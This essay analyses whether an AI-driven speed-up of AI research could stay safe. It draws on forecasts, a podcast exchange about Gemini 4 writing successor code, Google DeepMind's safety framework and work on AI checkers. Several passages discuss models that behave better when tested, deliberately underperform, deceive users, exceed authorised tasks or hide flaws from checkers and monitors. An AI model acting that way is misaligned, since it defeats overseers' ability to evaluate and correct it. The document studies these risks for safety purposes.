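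Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a better measure of how much a model has improved than its version number, because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's internal version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Two years of progress at the old rate, or about 30 points, takes a little over a year at the new rate. Patel's schedule allows six months for that jump and three for the next.

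The acceleration may also be smaller than those figures suggest. METR, which made the estimate, found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

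Higher scores don't always mean that a model can do a researcher's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless expects the loop to take off soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They mean AI that, working alone, would be more valuable to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks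 before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. From METR's guess, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that figure by November.

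They then extended the trend in several ways. A simple projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. A projection based on Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much faster they were working gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, since several rely on information from Anthropic.

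The forecast has also changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised that to about 75 per cent. After one report, the forecast then went from behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. The change is reasonable if METR is right, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

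*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, which contains much of what would help settle the argument about them. New chip designs, at least, would arrive too late to contribute much to an explosion in 2027. On Dean's 22-month cycle, a chip that engineers began designing in November 2026 would come back from the factory in September 2028. The explosion would have to come almost entirely from better software, running on chips that engineers had already designed.

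## Whether human approval and AI checkers would keep it safe

A software-driven intelligence explosion would leave developers little time to find a flaw in one model before that model helped write the next. Patel raised this scenario with Dean and Shazeer, using Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released, as his example.

### The exchange about Gemini 4

Dean had compared the problem to aircraft software, and Patel had replied that a 737 doesn't redesign itself. But aircraft makers do change their designs, and regulators examine a new version before it carries passengers. Developers could likewise examine every version of a self-improving model before using it. This only partly answers Patel, because his 1,000 versions in a couple of years would mean a new one about every 17 and a half hours. A misaligned model might also behave better because someone is testing it, which an aircraft can't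 do.

Shazeer said that analysing text seems to be easier than generating it, so language models could read what other models produce and identify the dangerous parts. He believed this would solve many of the control problems. He added that companies have a commercial reason to get good at it, because safety often limits what they can deploy.

Unsatisfied, Patel asked them to suppose that Gemini 3 or 4 is writing much of the training code for its successors and the staff just look it over. He added that AI systems would eventually write much of the code for Shazeer's checkers too. He asked what Dean and Shazeer would "want to know for sure", and what test they would run, before letting Gemini 4 do this work.

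Dean answered that the system would explore ideas for algorithms and collect results, and people would then decide whether to put a particular change into the core code. He said Google could then benefit from a system that improves itself under human oversight, without letting it go "full-on self-improving" unsupervised. He added that developers should understand what a system is likely to do and should not deploy harmful ones. He granted that the problem wasn't easy, but didn't name any result that would make him keep Gemini 4 away from the code. Shazeer repeated that models would check themselves and one another, and said that people, too, find it easier to recognise something than to produce it. Neither addressed Patel's point about who would write the checkers.

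### What a person can catch

Under Dean's procedure, people only have to judge the ideas that survive testing. In the earlier example with invented error rates, about 1,500 of 100,000 ideas passed two rounds of small experiments. A reviewer who spent an hour on each would need 38 working weeks, and ten reviewers would need about four. Google could easily afford ten reviewers. But on Patel's schedule the last jump takes a single month, so they would be busy for all of it, and an hour may not be long enough to find a fault that the author has tried to hide.

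*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) provides some evidence on review at higher speed. It followed 802 developers at a firm that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That is encouraging, but the same share of twice as many changes means about twice as many reversals, and reversals count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Dean also hoped for a much larger speedup than the one in this study, with the search for ideas becoming 100 times faster.

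A larger difficulty is that Dean's reviewers would judge changes by experimental results, which show whether a change raises the score being measured. If a change made the next model better at mathematics and slightly more willing to deceive its users, a mathematics score would show only the improvement. Reviewers would need a separate test to detect the deception, so Dean's procedure requires the kind of test Patel was asking for.

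### Google's own rules

Google already had a policy on models that do AI research. In May 2024, about seven months before the probable recording date, the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed machine-learning research as one of four areas of severe risk. The second version, published eight days before the episode, recommended particularly high security for models with dangerous abilities in this area (Google DeepMind, 2025). When Patel asked about safety, Dean cited Google's Responsible AI principles and his paper on shaping AI, but not the framework.

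Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two thresholds for AI research in version 3.1, which was published on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest version on the company's list in late July. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind warns that unrestricted access to a model at the automation level could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against the rapidly improving systems that might follow.

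These thresholds are more definite than anything Dean offered, but a model reaches the acceleration level only after progress has sped up, and by then it has already been contributing to its successors. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

A further threshold, closer to what Patel wanted to know, deals with the model's behaviour towards its overseers. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then assesses the danger periodically, including from high-risk internal uses. If the danger is too great, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the reasoning that the model writes out as it works.

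For a model that reaches any of these levels, the company draws up safeguards, tests them and estimates the remaining risk. At the acceleration and automation levels, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to allow the use. Google DeepMind requires this decision for releases outside the company and for high-risk uses inside it, but not for "further development" of the model. If the company considers writing training code for the next Gemini a high-risk use, people must approve the step Patel was worried about before it happens. Otherwise, the policy could let that step go ahead without approval.

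The people who approve a model also work for the company that wants to use it. The framework's one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify who makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the section as thin and the policy as still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and that it weighs safety against innovation.

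Google has since faced Patel's question in practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first Gemini 4 model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it found that some components of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. If it is right that there was no such acceleration, Argon had not met the definition of the acceleration level. A laboratory with the speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic would struggle to argue that it was below Google's threshold.

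Both findings are about how much of the research Gemini does. They don't establish whether the code it contributes is sound, which Patel also worried about. That is hard to test if a model can tell when it is being tested. Google DeepMind treats this as a real possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, which covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

### When people do say no

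Human approval would be worth little if companies always approved, but in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

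This supports Dean, because a company with strong competitors gave up a product when its staff disliked what they found. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the staff could act because the tests exposed the problem, and a model that deceived people more skilfully might have passed. Shelving a product also doesn't by itself keep a model out of the company's research, where Patel's loop would run.

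### Models that check models

Shazeer's claim is true of many problems. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly to confirm that they produce a given number, but finding the primes from that number can be impractical. The claim is less convincing when the author is trying to hide something. A programmer can plant a flaw in just one of a million lines, but a reviewer has to consider them all. Checking that a program does what it should is also a different task from checking that it does nothing else.

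Machine-checked proofs avoid part of this difficulty, because an ordinary program checks every step and nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such work used to take people years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

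Such proofs also weaken Patel's objection that AI will write the checkers. Developers can keep using the same proof-checking program, written and inspected by people, no matter how many generations of models write the proofs. But someone has to state exactly what the proof should establish. For one library, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Nobody knows how to write a comparable statement for "this model will pursue what its developers intend". A laboratory could prove that its training code has no memory errors and still train a misaligned model with it.

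AI systems can also help with safety problems where solutions can be scored but not proved correct. At Anthropic, agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that automation can speed up safety work as well as work on making models more capable. But people had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them, whereas in Patel's scenario nobody has noticed the original mistake.

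Models do much worse when they have to judge which safety research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so the score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two other new models scored close to chance.

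The experts' labels are opinions, not records of which proposals worked, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. Still, it would be rash to let these models choose a laboratory's safety research. The contrast with the 123 libraries is large, and a difference in how much text the models had to read doesn't explain it. A proof either passes or fails, but judging a proposal requires predicting what will matter. Dean's decision about which learning algorithm to adopt falls between the two, because experiments can measure the gain but not every consequence.

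Models may also be poor judges of their own work. In tests Hong described for Epoch AI in November, models preferred their own output to better work by people. They also tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. If the same model writes and checks the work, it may well make the same errors of judgement both times, although a model that overrates its own report won't necessarily overlook a harmful change in code.

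Even a small chance that a checker has the same fault as the AI researcher can let many more harmful changes through. Suppose the researcher makes ten harmful changes and the checker catches 99 per cent of such changes. On average, 0.1 of them will get through. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the checker shares the researcher's fault and misses all ten, the average rises to about 1.1 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10).

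A better checker of the same kind hardly helps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent lowers the average only from 1.09 to 1.01, and adding a second copy lowers it only to about 1.00, because both copies have the same fault. A second checker that caught only 90 per cent of harmful changes, but didn't share the fault and made its mistakes independently, would lower the average to 0.11. The 10 per cent is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. Still, the calculation suggests that a laboratory should look for checkers that differ from the author, such as a model with separate training data, a proof-checking program or a person.

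That makes Dean's and Shazeer's remedies more useful together than alone. Suppose the ten harmful changes are hidden among 10,000, and the checker also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 110 changes, few enough for people to study carefully. They would also have to examine a random sample of the changes it passed, since the flagged ones would not reveal a shared fault. This works only if people can recognise a harmful change, which will become harder if the models come to understand the code better than people do.

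### Misuse and access

Patel's million evil Jeff Deans were copies of a model that had gone wrong by itself, but at the end of the exchange his guests turned to the danger that people might use a sound model for harm. Dean had already mentioned misinformation and the automated hacking of computer systems. He proposed giving people access through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model, or through an ordinary user interface. The model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can see how people use it and limit what it does.

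Shazeer wanted to give people power and close off "as few parts of the space as we can". But he opposed letting someone create "a million evil software engineers", since they would hurt others. Dean agreed. But you can't always tell from a request whether it would lead to harm. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the same program.

Anthropic sets restrictions according to who is using the model. In November 2026, it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This gives most customers nearly all of the model's capabilities, as Shazeer wanted, and relies on the control over access that Dean described. It also makes the approval process a target,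 because an attacker who gets into an approved organisation can use the less restricted model.

Google instead staggered the release of Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public on 30 September 2026 (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). A small group of testers, chosen with cyber defence in mind, got it first, and others were to follow once Google judged it robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Defenders therefore had a 13-day head start, enough to repair some weaknesses but very short for an organisation that updates its software a few times a year.

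None of these controls apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The best ones are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. Google DeepMind notes that releasing a model's parameters may let people remove its safeguards. Theft could have the same effect, which is why so much of the framework is about security. Unless open-weight developers hold back models with a dangerous ability, controls on an interface can only delay that ability's spread by months.

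The delay would protect more if progress sped up. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, a six-month lead amounted to about 7 points at the pace before October 2025 and amounts to about 14 at the pace since. But open-weight models can weaken the controls on closed ones. When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards against misuse are enough, it considers what other public models can already do. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar one is already available with few safeguards. Each developer could apply that reasoning correctly and still help make dangerous abilities widely available.
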